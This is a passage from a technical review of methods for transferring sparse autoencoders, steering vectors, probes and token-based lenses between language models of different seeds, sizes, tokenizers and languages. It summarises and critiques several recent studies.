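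Rare tokens can cause the same problem. If model A gives a token a probability of one in a million and model B gives it one in a hundred million, their log-ratios differ by 4.6, but the difference barely affects the average prediction loss. So two models can both predict text very well even though no linear map closely relates their final activations.

The argument also covers only the final activation. Earlier layers can arrange their information in any way that later layers can undo, so a shared vocabulary by itself implies nothing about the middle layers, which contain most of the features of interest.

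### Writing weights as lists of tokens

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the token vocabulary to interpret the whole network. Any vector $v$ in the residual stream can be multiplied by $E$, the matrix that scores tokens at the output, as though the model were about to make a prediction. This gives every token a score, and a person can read the highest-scoring tokens. Earlier researchers had done this for activations and for the vectors that an MLP adds to the stream. The paper extended the method to all the weights of a transformer.

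If $E'$ satisfies $EE' = I$, then $v = (vE)E'$, so converting a vector $v$ to token scores and back loses nothing. Every inner product inside the model therefore equals an inner product over tokens. For an attention module, the comparison of queries with keys becomes a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. In practice, the researchers use the transpose of $E$ instead of an exact inverse, because people can only read the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and with the exact inverse the top entries represent the vector poorly.

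If this is right, two models with the same tokenizer have a common space in which their weights can be compared without running either model on text. Dar and colleagues took two copies of BERT (an older transformer that predicts masked words) trained from different seeds, converted each layer's weights into token scores, and compared them. Layer $i$ of one copy aligned well with layer $i$ of the other, even though BERT has a nonlinear step before its output scores that the theory does not account for.

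They also moved activations from one model to another by multiplying by $E_A$ and then by an inverse of $E_B$. Apart from the reference token, this is the matrix $M$ derived above. The linear identifiability result supports this only at the last layer and only when the two models' predictions are equal, so using it elsewhere assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the output. The results suggest that this is partly true. They used this method to join a model fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones to a model without that training. In 30% of cases, the hybrid reached 70% accuracy with no further training, compared with about 50% for guessing.

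### Token geometry within a model family

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) asked whether models of different sizes arrange their tokens in the same shape. They sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated these cosines across models, much as CKA does with activations.

The correlations were mostly high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. The Gemma 2 models were an exception that Lee and colleagues could not explain. The larger Llama 3 models learn separate embeddings and unembeddings, whereas many smaller models use one matrix for both. In these larger models, only the unembeddings agreed well with those of other models in the family. Lee and colleagues do not settle why, but the result suggests that unembeddings are the more reliable reference.

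They found similar agreement in small neighbourhoods. For each token, they computed the weighted mixture of its ten nearest neighbours that best reproduces its vector. Most tokens had nearly the same weights in different models. For some tokens, the weights had nothing in common across models. These tokens may be in the tokenizer but absent from the training text, which would leave their vectors close to their random starting values. A token can therefore be in the shared vocabulary but useless as a reference point.

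Lee and colleagues built Emb2Emb, a method for moving steering vectors between models. It fits a least-squares map between the two models' unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens, then applies that map to a steering vector from a middle layer. They report that vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models can steer the 8-billion-parameter one. To test this, they gave the larger model questions with two answers, one of which showed the target behaviour (such as sycophancy or refusal), and measured how steering changed the answers' probabilities.

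Emb2Emb's success is a little surprising, because an unembedding vector detects something in an activation, while a steering vector adds something to it. A map fitted on unembedding vectors suits steering vectors only if it is close to a rotation, so this success is indirect evidence that the models in a family differ by roughly a rotation, at least along the directions tested. The models may also have seen much of the same text, which Lee and colleagues assume but cannot confirm.

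### Models that share their output weights, and models that do not

A more direct test is to train several models, force some of them to use identical token vectors, and see whether their middle layers then agree. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), an unreviewed study by an independent researcher, did this with very small transformers.

The small models have two layers, a width of 64 and about 104,000 parameters. They read sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position they output the current bracket, the number of brackets still open, and whether the sequence has contained an error so far. McCann trained one model normally, then trained four more with the first model's embedding and output weights copied in and frozen. Five other models started from independent random weights. To check whether the findings held for ordinary text, McCann also used nine public versions of Pythia-70m,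 a language model of width 512, trained with different seeds. These models share a tokenizer but no weights.

For each group, McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one model and applied it to the activations of the others. McCann then fitted an orthogonal Procrustes rotation $R$ from each of the other models' activations to the first model's and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations. The table gives the explained variance at the internal layers, and the Pythia rows also include the point just before the first layer.

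| Models | Before rotation | After rotation | Distance of $R$ from the identity | Expected for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, shared input and output weights | below zero | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Brackets, independent | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.8 to 11.25 | 11.3 |
| Pythia-70m, nine seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.0 |

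Sharing the token vectors did not give the models shared coordinates, even though the bracket models with shared weights also made almost identical predictions, diverging from the first model by less than 0.0002 nats on average. The linear identifiability argument explains how their coordinates could still differ. The models don't meet its condition that the tokens span the space, because the 40 tokens, nine possible depths and error flag in their outputs provide at most 48 independent score differences for 64 dimensions. Even the last layer can therefore rotate in the directions that don't affect the outputs, and the layers below are less constrained.

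The distances in the table show how much the shared weights kept the coordinates from rotating. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions, $\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ sums how much each coordinate axis still points in its original direction. The trace would be 64 if nothing had moved. It is between about 7 and 20 with shared weights, and between about 1 and 6 without them. In the Pythia models it is close to zero, out of a possible 512.

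McCann goes further and claims that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniform random draws. The main evidence is a test on the eigenvalues of $R$, which returned a p-value of about 1.000 for all 56 rotations. This is weak evidence, because the test assumes independent values, while the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so are spread unusually evenly. Moving every coordinate one place along in a single long cycle would also produce evenly spread eigenvalues, though it is not random. McCann excludes such renumberings separately, by showing that the nearest one is hardly closer to $R$ than chance allows. Whether the rotation is uniform matters little for transfer, as long as one can find it.

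A high reconstruction score after rotation may show mainly that $R$ has lined up the directions of large variance. McCann made artificial activations from random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real ones in the bracket models, and the SAE reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann presents this to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails, but it also means that an SAE can score above 0.9 on input that contains no features, if that input has the right mean and covariance. McCann also describes fitting each rotation and testing the SAE on the same activations, and doesn't mention held-out text.

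Comparing individual features is more informative. McCann ran the first model's SAE on two models and correlated how strongly each feature responded at the same positions. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Between 15% and 51% of the features, depending on the layer, reached a correlation above 0.5. Rotation clearly helps, but at most layers a majority of features still did not respond in the same way, so the results support a much weaker claim than that the feature dictionaries are the same up to a rotation.

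McCann used the same approach to study changes during training, comparing one Pythia model at step 3,000 with its final version at step 143,000. The final version's SAE explained 0.91 of the variance in its own model's activations. Its score fell to −0.86 on the step-3,000 activations and recovered to 0.73 after rotation. The result comes from one layer of one model, and McCann advises against relying on it.

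### Three outcomes for steering vectors

McCann also took steering vectors from the first bracket model and added them, unrotated, to the four models that shared its token vectors. The results fell into three groups.

A vector that changes the reported depth worked as well in the other models as in its own, because the frozen output weights read depth along a fixed direction. A vector that suppresses the error flag needed about four times the strength to have the same effect in the other models. McCann attributes this to the output weights fixing only part of the vector's direction, while the models compute the flag differently.

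McCann reports "inverted" transfer for a third vector, which strengthens the signal for closing brackets. At a low strength, the vector had no effect in the original model but reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points in the other models. At twice that strength, its effect was more than eight times as large in the others as in the original.

All three vectors tested on Pythia-70m, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, also fell into the inverted group. At every strength, they changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much in models trained from other seeds as in the model they came from. But Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used here, records how far the output probabilities move and not in which direction, so it cannot show that a vector meant to make text more positive made it more negative. A random rotation would not be expected to reverse the vectors either, because in 512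 dimensions it sends almost every direction to one nearly perpendicular to it. The vectors probably did not match any particular feature in the other models and disrupted them as a random vector might. Testing a random vector of the same length would have settled this, but McCann does not report such a test.

McCann recommends rotating the steering vector before adding it to fix this, but the paper gives no results for rotated vectors. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a companion post, predicts that rotation will help. The study therefore shows that a steering vector can fail when moved between seeds without a map, but not how well it works with one.

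### Decoders that match when they should not

One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with the rest. Besides moving one SAE between models, McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the SAEs' decoder directions $d_i$ without rotating them. In the Pythia models, at least 99% of the entries at the intermediate layers had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with an entry in the other dictionary, and the average best cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

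A random rotation between two models should keep their features from lining up. If the second model is a rotated version of the first, a feature along $d_i$ in the first lies along the rotated direction in the second, and the cosine between the two directions is typically about 0.04 in size. Taking the best match from a dictionary of 4,096 entries raises that to roughly 0.16. In the bracket models, McCann found 0.89, where chance would give somewhat under 0.4.

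McCann explains the conflict by saying that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated coordinate frame. This doesn't resolve it, because a decoder has to produce activations in its own model's coordinates and must therefore rotate with them.

A possible cause is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Programs often reset the random seed before each training run, so entry 17 of every SAE would start with the same direction. If training moved the entries only a little, they would still match at the end, whatever the models had learned. This would also fit the high scores on pure noise, because large sets of random directions can reconstruct activations fairly well. The entries' responses in different models were also almost uncorrelated before rotation.

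*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that for one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 entries that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. McCann's dictionaries agreed three times as well even though they came from different models, which is surprising, but two differences between the studies weaken the contrast. McCann's dictionaries are far smaller, and they use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, which the 2025 study found to be more stable than Top-k.

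McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, so this explanation remains a conjecture. It would be easy to test by training the SAEs from different seeds, or by measuring how far each entry moved from its starting point. If the rotation account is right, the cosines should be near chance before rotation and high after it, which can be checked without new models. Until someone runs these checks, the 0.9 figure is not evidence that the models share features.

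### Giving every word a direction in the middle layers

McCann's bracket models show that the token vectors at the two ends of a network need not determine the representations in between. One way to address this is to examine how each direction in the middle layers affects the output. Murphy and Brostow (2026) do this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026 to study Claude models.

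A small change $\delta$ in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ causes some change in the final activation. For small enough changes the relation is linear, and the matrix that describes it is the Jacobian. It varies from text to text, so the J-lens averages it over many texts and positions, adding up the effects on the current and all later positions. Call the average $J_\ell$. With vectors written as columns, the J-lens vector of token $t$ is

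$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t,$$

and the change in the token's score is then proportional to $v_t^\top\delta$ on average, if one ignores changes in the final normalisation. In other words, $v_t$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce token $t$, now or later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives back the plain unembedding vector, which is what Dar and colleagues use at every layer.

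Each word that two models share has a middle-layer vector in each model, so a researcher can fit a map between the models on some words and test it on others. Murphy and Brostow studied 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They first used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the models' cosines between words. Across families, CKA averaged 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

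Much of this agreement comes from the unembeddings alone, which score 0.64. When the researchers kept a model's trained unembedding but replaced its layers with random ones, the score was still 0.57. The trained layers therefore add about 0.2. After the researchers removed what word co-occurrence statistics and standard word vectors could predict, the late-layer score was 0.72, so the agreement does not come only from which words appear together in text.

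To test cause and effect, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and applied it to 300 others that shared no stem with them. Adding a word's vector to a model has side effects on other words. Pushing a model towards "dog", for instance, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They compared each transferred vector's side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 late in the network. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words gave no correlation. A linear map fitted on plain unembedding vectors reached only 0.68.

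This is better evidence for a near-rotation than McCann's reconstruction scores, because it tests individual words that were not used in the fit. But J-lens vectors may not be the best thing to align. Maps fitted on ordinary activations for the same words transferred slightly better, if anything, between language models, scoring 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map.

The J-lens has the advantage of working on any model whose outputs have names. An image classifier has a row of output weights for each class, and one can trace these back through its layers in the same way. The next table shows the results of Murphy and Brostow's rotations of vectors from language models into other kinds of model and, in the last row, from another kind of model into a language model.

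| Receiving model and measure | Rotated vector | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images: names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL, which generates images: draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers: rise in the class's relative score, in nats | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Language models, given a classifier's vector: rise in the word's relative score, in nats | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

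In one Qwen3-VL experiment, the image showed two dogs side by side. The researchers took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only on text. They rotated this difference and added it to the left half of the image. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant on the left and still a dog on the right. Across many such pairs, it named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time, compared with 0.05% when they added nothing.

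Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, which may have aligned them with language models. The effect is much smaller in the 19 ImageNet classifiers, which were trained without text. A rotated vector has about a fifth of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and two-thirds of the increase goes to closely related classes. The intended class came out ahead of all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The rotated vector seems to carry mostly the general category, with some information about the particular class.

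The method failed on image models that learned without labels, such as DINOv2. Their J-lens vectors matched those of language models less closely than vectors from networks with random layers did, although their activations did align. Murphy and Brostow conclude that J-lens vectors align only when models are trained all the way through to a meaningful output. This makes sense if the output vocabulary ties the models together, because the lens has nothing to trace back in a model without one.

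Murphy and Brostow also consider why a rotation comes so close to the best linear map, when training for prediction guarantees only an invertible one. Normalisation is part of the reason because it fixes the angles inside each model, but it acts on each model separately and can't make those angles match between models. A rotation between two sets of J-lens vectors exists exactly when the models have the same pattern of side effects, up to an overall scale. The researchers suspect that the models share this pattern because both have learned the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic representation hypothesis holds, but they have not tested this.

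### Different tokenizers

To compare families with different token lists, Murphy and Brostow use only words that are a single token in all five tokenizers. With some further filters, such as a minimum length, this leaves 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. That is plenty for fitting a rotation, but the list excludes most rare and technical words, so a feature about a technical subject may lie far from any of the words used in the fit.

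Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) developed a more general way to align token lists in *TokSuite*. They trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture and training data mixture but different tokenizers. The smallest vocabulary has 259 entries, mostly single bytes, and the largest has more than 256,000. To give the models the same starting point, the team built the union of all 14 vocabularies.

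Some tokenizers mark a token that continues a word, while others mark the space before a new word, and tokenizers also differ in how they represent the start of a text. The researchers removed these differences, then treated two tokens as the same entry if they consist of the same bytes. Each model keeps its own token numbers, and a table translates them into positions in the union of the vocabularies. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies begin training with identical embeddings.

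Altıntaş and colleagues use this to compare how well the models perform, but the table is equally useful for transfer, because the tokens that two vocabularies share provide the pairs needed to fit a map. The shared starting point resembles McCann's shared weights, except that training can move the embeddings afterwards.

However, identical tokens do not always mean the same thing in different models. If one tokenizer has a single token for "dogs" and another splits the word into "dog" and "s", the token "dog" nearly always means one dog in the first model but can be singular or part of a plural in the second. The meaning of a token therefore depends partly on the rest of the vocabulary. Models can also differ in how much text they trained on. All 14 models trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is around 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-based tokenizer and 471 for that of Gemma 2,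 so a difference between two of the models could come from the text they trained on as well as from how they split it.

### Different languages

Models trained on different languages are an extreme case of this mismatch. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language. The models in its main comparison have the same design and 125 million parameters, but separate vocabularies and training texts. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English texts.

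The models had no shared tokens, so the researchers used translated sentences as the reference. They ran each sentence through one model and its translation through the other, then averaged each model's activations over the sentence, giving later positions more weight. Across all 36 pairs of nine languages, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for sentences paired at random. CKA for true translations was higher between related languages (0.82 for English and German) than between distant ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic), and it rose steadily with more training data.

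When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words instead, using software to match each word with its translation, the score fell to 0.38, against 0.03 for random pairs. Word and sentence scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the models agree less on single words than on sentences. This is plausible because words rarely have exact equivalents in another language, and a model that processes text from left to right has only part of the sentence available when it processes a word.

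They then fitted maps between the models on translated sentences. More flexible maps had a lower reconstruction error than a rotation but were worse at retrieval, which means placing a sentence closest to its own translation. The researchers attribute the worse retrieval to its dependence on angles, which only the rotation preserves.

In the last test, Zhou and colleagues gave the German model the beginning of a factual statement about a capital city and replaced its activation with a rotated one from the English model, which was processing a statement about a different country. In most cases, the German model's prediction switched to that country's capital. The result also held for other target languages and nearly matched what they got by moving activations within a single model. The German model could therefore use information from a network that shared none of its tokens or training text.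 Capitals are among the most frequently repeated facts in any language, so rarer knowledge may not transfer as well.

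## Moving a sparse autoencoder from one model to another

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers would like to convert one they already have for a smaller model. Conversion is easiest between a base model and the chat model trained from it, because the chat model starts with the base model's weights and largely keeps the same coordinates. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Kissane and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base models directly to the chat versions, without a map. This worked surprisingly well for models up to Mistral 7B, except on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that starts a text. It failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed unusually widely. For Mistral, the base SAE had been trained on 800 million tokens, and training it on 5 million more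 made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on the chat model.

Models of different sizes don't share a starting point, and their activations differ in width. Chen and colleagues showed how to convert an SAE between such models with a pair of fitted maps. The final version of their paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

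### Two maps and a round trip

Call the smaller model A and the larger one B. Chen and colleagues fit one affine map up from A to B and another down from B to A:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow.$$

They train both at once, on activations from the same tokens, to minimise

$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\rVert^2,$$

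with each squared error averaged over the vector's entries. The first two terms are ordinary regression. The other two penalise a round trip that does not return to where it began, so they push the maps towards being inverses of each other. An exact inverse is impossible in one direction, because B's activations don't fit into A's smaller space without loss. After trying several values, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout.

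The training text was 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the test text was the next 1,000 samples. The table gives the average next-token loss in nats. "A into B" means model A runs up to its chosen layer and model B finishes the computation.

| Models A and B | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | A to B and back | B to A and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
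| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

GPT-2 small stitched into medium scores 3.08, almost the same as small alone, although medium's later layers are capable of much better. Those layers receive only what small has computed by its sixth layer, and a linear map cannot add to it. In the other direction, small's weaker later layers limit the result because they have to finish the computation.

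Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model is consistently the bottleneck. This fits the hybrid with a loss of 3.08 well, but the other five hybrids do clearly worse than the smaller model alone. The Gemma hybrid that starts in 2B has a loss 0.76 nats higher than 2B's own, so it typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that 2B does. The stitch itself must be losing something that the later layers need.

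In the last column, activations go from B to A and back, so they land in the same subspace of B as activations mapped up from A. This round trip raises GPT-2 medium's loss by 0.04, while starting in GPT-2 small raises it by 0.31. The narrow subspace can therefore explain only a small part of the increase. Most of it comes from information that small's activations lack or hold in a form a linear map can't translate. The subspace matters more in the Gemma pair, where the round trip accounts for 0.30 of the 0.92 increase.

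The near-perfect recovery of A's activations after mapping them to B and back is less informative, because B's activations can hold all the information in A's and the training objective explicitly rewards recovering it.

### Converting the weights

To apply A's SAE to an activation $h$ from model B, one can map $h$ down to A, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Writing this out with the SAE's own formula gives

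$$T_\uparrow(\mathrm{SAE}(T_\downarrow(h))) = \Big(\sigma\big((hP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}\Big)P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow.$$

The only nonlinear step is $\sigma$, and both maps are affine, so each map can merge with the SAE layer next to it. Multiplying out the brackets leaves an SAE that works directly on B, with weights

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P_\downarrow W_{\text{enc}}, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = b_\downarrow W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}P_\uparrow, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}}P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow.$$

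The downward map converts the directions that detect features, and the upward map converts the directions that express them. This is the rule for two networks that differ by an invertible matrix $M$, with $P_\uparrow$ replacing $M$ and $P_\downarrow$ replacing $M^{-1}$. The round-trip penalty is useful because, if A's SAE reconstructed its input perfectly, the converted SAE's error on B would be exactly the error from mapping B's activations down to A and back up.

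The merger works only if the SAE reads raw activations. The SAEs OpenAI had released for GPT-2 small normalise their inputs, which puts another nonlinear step between the map and the encoder, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

Entry $i$ of the new dictionary comes from entry $i$ of the old one, so it keeps the old entry's number and any existing description. That description may not be accurate for the new entry.

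The new dictionary's directions are all mapped up from A, the smaller model, so they span at most $d_A$ dimensions, however many entries the dictionary has. For the Gemma pair, this means 2,304 of 9B's 3,584 dimensions, and the reconstruction cannot vary in the other 1,280. The encoder is limited in the same way, because any change in B's activation that $P_\downarrow$ maps to zero doesn't affect any entry's response. The converted SAE can neither detect nor express any feature 9B has in those dimensions.

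### How well the converted SAE works

Chen and colleagues measured the share of variance that each SAE leaves unexplained and how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. In each cell below, the first number is for the original SAE on model A, and the second is for the converted SAE on model B without further training.

| Models A and B | Unexplained variance | Rise in next-token loss |
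|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 0.17, then 0.52 | 0.36, then 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.11, then 0.39 | 0.08, then 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 0.21, then 0.42 | 0.50, then 0.85 |

The Gemma SAE, for instance, explains 79% of the variance in 2B and, after conversion, 58% in 9B. It stays about as sparse, with roughly 75 entries active at a time compared with 77 before. The converted SAEs are better than random ones, but a researcher could not use them in place of an SAE trained on the larger model.

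Chen and colleagues offer the narrow subspace as a partial explanation, but it can explain only a small part of the increase in loss for the two smaller pairs. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations down and back up raises its loss by 0.04 nats, and the original SAE raises GPT-2 small's loss by 0.08, yet putting the SAE in the middle of the round trip raises medium's loss by 0.96. In the Gemma pair, the two separate increases, 0.30 and 0.50, nearly add up to the total of 0.85. One possible reason for the excess in GPT-2 is that medium's activations, once mapped down, contain details that small's SAE has no features for. The round trip alone would preserve these details, but the SAE would discard them. If so, part of the increase reflects a real difference in features between the models, but nobody has tested this.

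*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead compares separately trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It fits a linear map from the 16,384 decoder directions of the 9B dictionary to those of the 2B one and reports a remaining error of about 114 in Frobenius norm. Random matrices of the same size gave much larger errors, which the paper calls strong evidence that the two feature spaces are close to linearly related.

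The number does not support that claim. If each direction has length one, as is usual for SAEs, the target matrix has a norm of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. A least-squares fit with 3,584 inputs will explain about 3,584/16,384 of the squared norm even if the target directions are unrelated to the inputs. The expected error is then $\sqrt{16{,}384 - 3{,}584}$, or about 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. A failed fit would not be surprising, since a dictionary's entries are numbered arbitrarily.

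### The converted SAE as a starting point

A converted SAE that is not good enough to use as it is may still be a good starting point for training. Chen and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia 160M, some from random weights and some from the converted Pythia 70M SAE. The runs that started from the converted SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation, counting the computation used to fit the maps. The advantage was similar with GPT-2.

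For dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, fitting the maps takes $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, just over 1% of the $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for a full SAE run on the larger model. These counts assume that the activations are already stored, so they exclude the compute needed to run the language models.

With a small dictionary, training an SAE takes so little compute that fitting the maps uses more than it saves. There is also a saving only if you already have the smaller model's SAE or want it anyway. Training that SAE takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, more than half the compute of the larger run and so more than the starting point can save.

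The advantage should also shrink in longer runs. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the form $AC^{-\beta}$ to the reconstruction error after $C$ operations. For GPT-2 medium, $\beta$ was 0.15 from random weights and 0.10 from the converted dictionary. For Pythia, the values were 0.16 and 0.14. The error starts lower with the converted dictionary but falls more slowly, so the fitted curves eventually cross. The published exponents are rounded too coarsely to calculate where, and the researchers describe the fits as approximate.

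Some entries of an SAE never become active, and as a side effect, the converted dictionary carries these dead entries over to the new one. The usual training recipe includes an extra term that revives them, but Chen and colleagues had switched it off to make the compute easier to count.

The entries also changed direction less during training than entries that started from random directions. The researchers take this to suggest that conversion puts features close to their final positions. The smaller change also means a close match between the two finished dictionaries would be weak evidence that the models share features, because one dictionary began as a copy of the other.

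### Probes

The same maps can move single vectors. A probe with weight vector $w$ on model A becomes $P_\downarrow w$ on model B, which is the same as mapping B's activations down to A's space and applying the original probe.

Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M on eight datasets, each with a yes-or-no property to predict. A transferred probe on the full activation was about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160M model. They also built sparse probes, which use only a few SAE entries. They chose the 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 entries whose average response in the small model differed most between positive and negative examples. They then used the same-numbered entries of the converted SAE in the larger model.

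Without retraining, the sparse probes did better than probes on random entries for most datasets, but they did poorly on datasets about code and language. Retraining them on the same entries brought their accuracy close to that of a probe on the larger model's own SAE. So for code and language, the selected entries still carried the information, but the old weights and thresholds no longer fit the entries' responses.

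### Steering into another language

For steering, Chen and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and tried to make each model answer in one of 20 European languages. Instead of adding a fixed amount of a language's steering vector $v$, which has length one, they set the activation's component along $v$ to its average value on text in the target language:

$$h' = h + (\bar z - h\cdot v)\,v.$$

To transfer the vector, they multiplied it by $P_\uparrow$ or $P_\downarrow$, rescaled it to length one, and measured $\bar z$ again in the receiving model, so the direction came from the other model but the strength did not. They ran 163 prompts, none of which asked for a foreign language, and used software to identify the language of each answer. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language for some of the languages. Without steering, that percentage was never above 1%.

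| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The transferred vector works nearly as well as the model's own for German and Spanish, but the transfer fails almost completely for Czech and Hungarian. The German and Spanish results are stronger evidence than a change in output probabilities would be, because a random vector is very unlikely to produce German answers.

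The comparison with 9B's own vectors is less reliable than it looks. The transferred vector far outperforms the model's own for several languages, including French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. But the ten languages on which 9B's own vectors scored below 20% are consecutive when sorted by language code, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro). This pattern has no obvious linguistic explanation and may point to a fault in that part of the experiment. The 2B results don't show it.

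The Greek case shows that a transfer can fail even when the receiving model has the feature. Both models have a direction that produces Greek about 85% of the time, but the map from 2B to 9B fails to connect them. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the text they fitted the maps on. If that text contains little Greek, errors in the Greek direction add almost nothing to the training loss. An obvious next test would be to fit the maps on text in many languages.

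The researchers had less success transferring vectors for formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals, between the chat versions of the two models. Transferred vectors never beat the receiving model's own, and those from the small model to the large one were mostly weak. The text used to fit the maps is again a likely cause. The researchers computed these vectors at the end of a prompt, after the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, and the maps had never been trained on such markers. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples.

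### Which features transfer

Chen and colleagues scored each entry of the converted dictionary to see what kinds of feature survive. They multiplied the entry's response at each position by the amount its direction raises the score of the token that actually comes next, which approximates how much the entry helps the prediction there. The entry's score is the correlation between these products in the two models. A high correlation means the entry is active in the same places in both models and favours the right tokens to a similar degree.

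To separate structural entries from semantic ones, they had Gemma 2 9B rewrite each sentence in a set five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." An entry that is active somewhere in all six versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, counts as structural. An entry that is active in only some of them, such as one for food, counts as semantic.

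In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently. Many semantic features were among those that transferred best, but many others were among the worst. The pattern was similar in the Pythia and Gemma pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly to represent increasingly specific meanings, while handling basic grammar in much the same way as smaller models.

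However, structural features are also active more often. Chen and colleagues point out that the squared error therefore favors maps that preserve their directions. This would produce the same pattern even if both models had every semantic feature, and it could also explain the failures in Greek and Czech. Comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often would help separate the two explanations. The sorting is also noisy, since an entry that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural if every rewritten sentence keeps that word.

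The third group consists of functional features, which affect how the network processes text more than which word it predicts. Entropy features, for example, write strongly into directions that have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. This makes the activation longer without favouring any token, so the final normalisation shrinks the rest of the activation and the model becomes less confident. Chen and colleagues found two such features in GPT-2 small. After conversion to GPT-2 medium, both still had large responses and still pointed mostly into directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The researchers did not test whether the features change medium's confidence.

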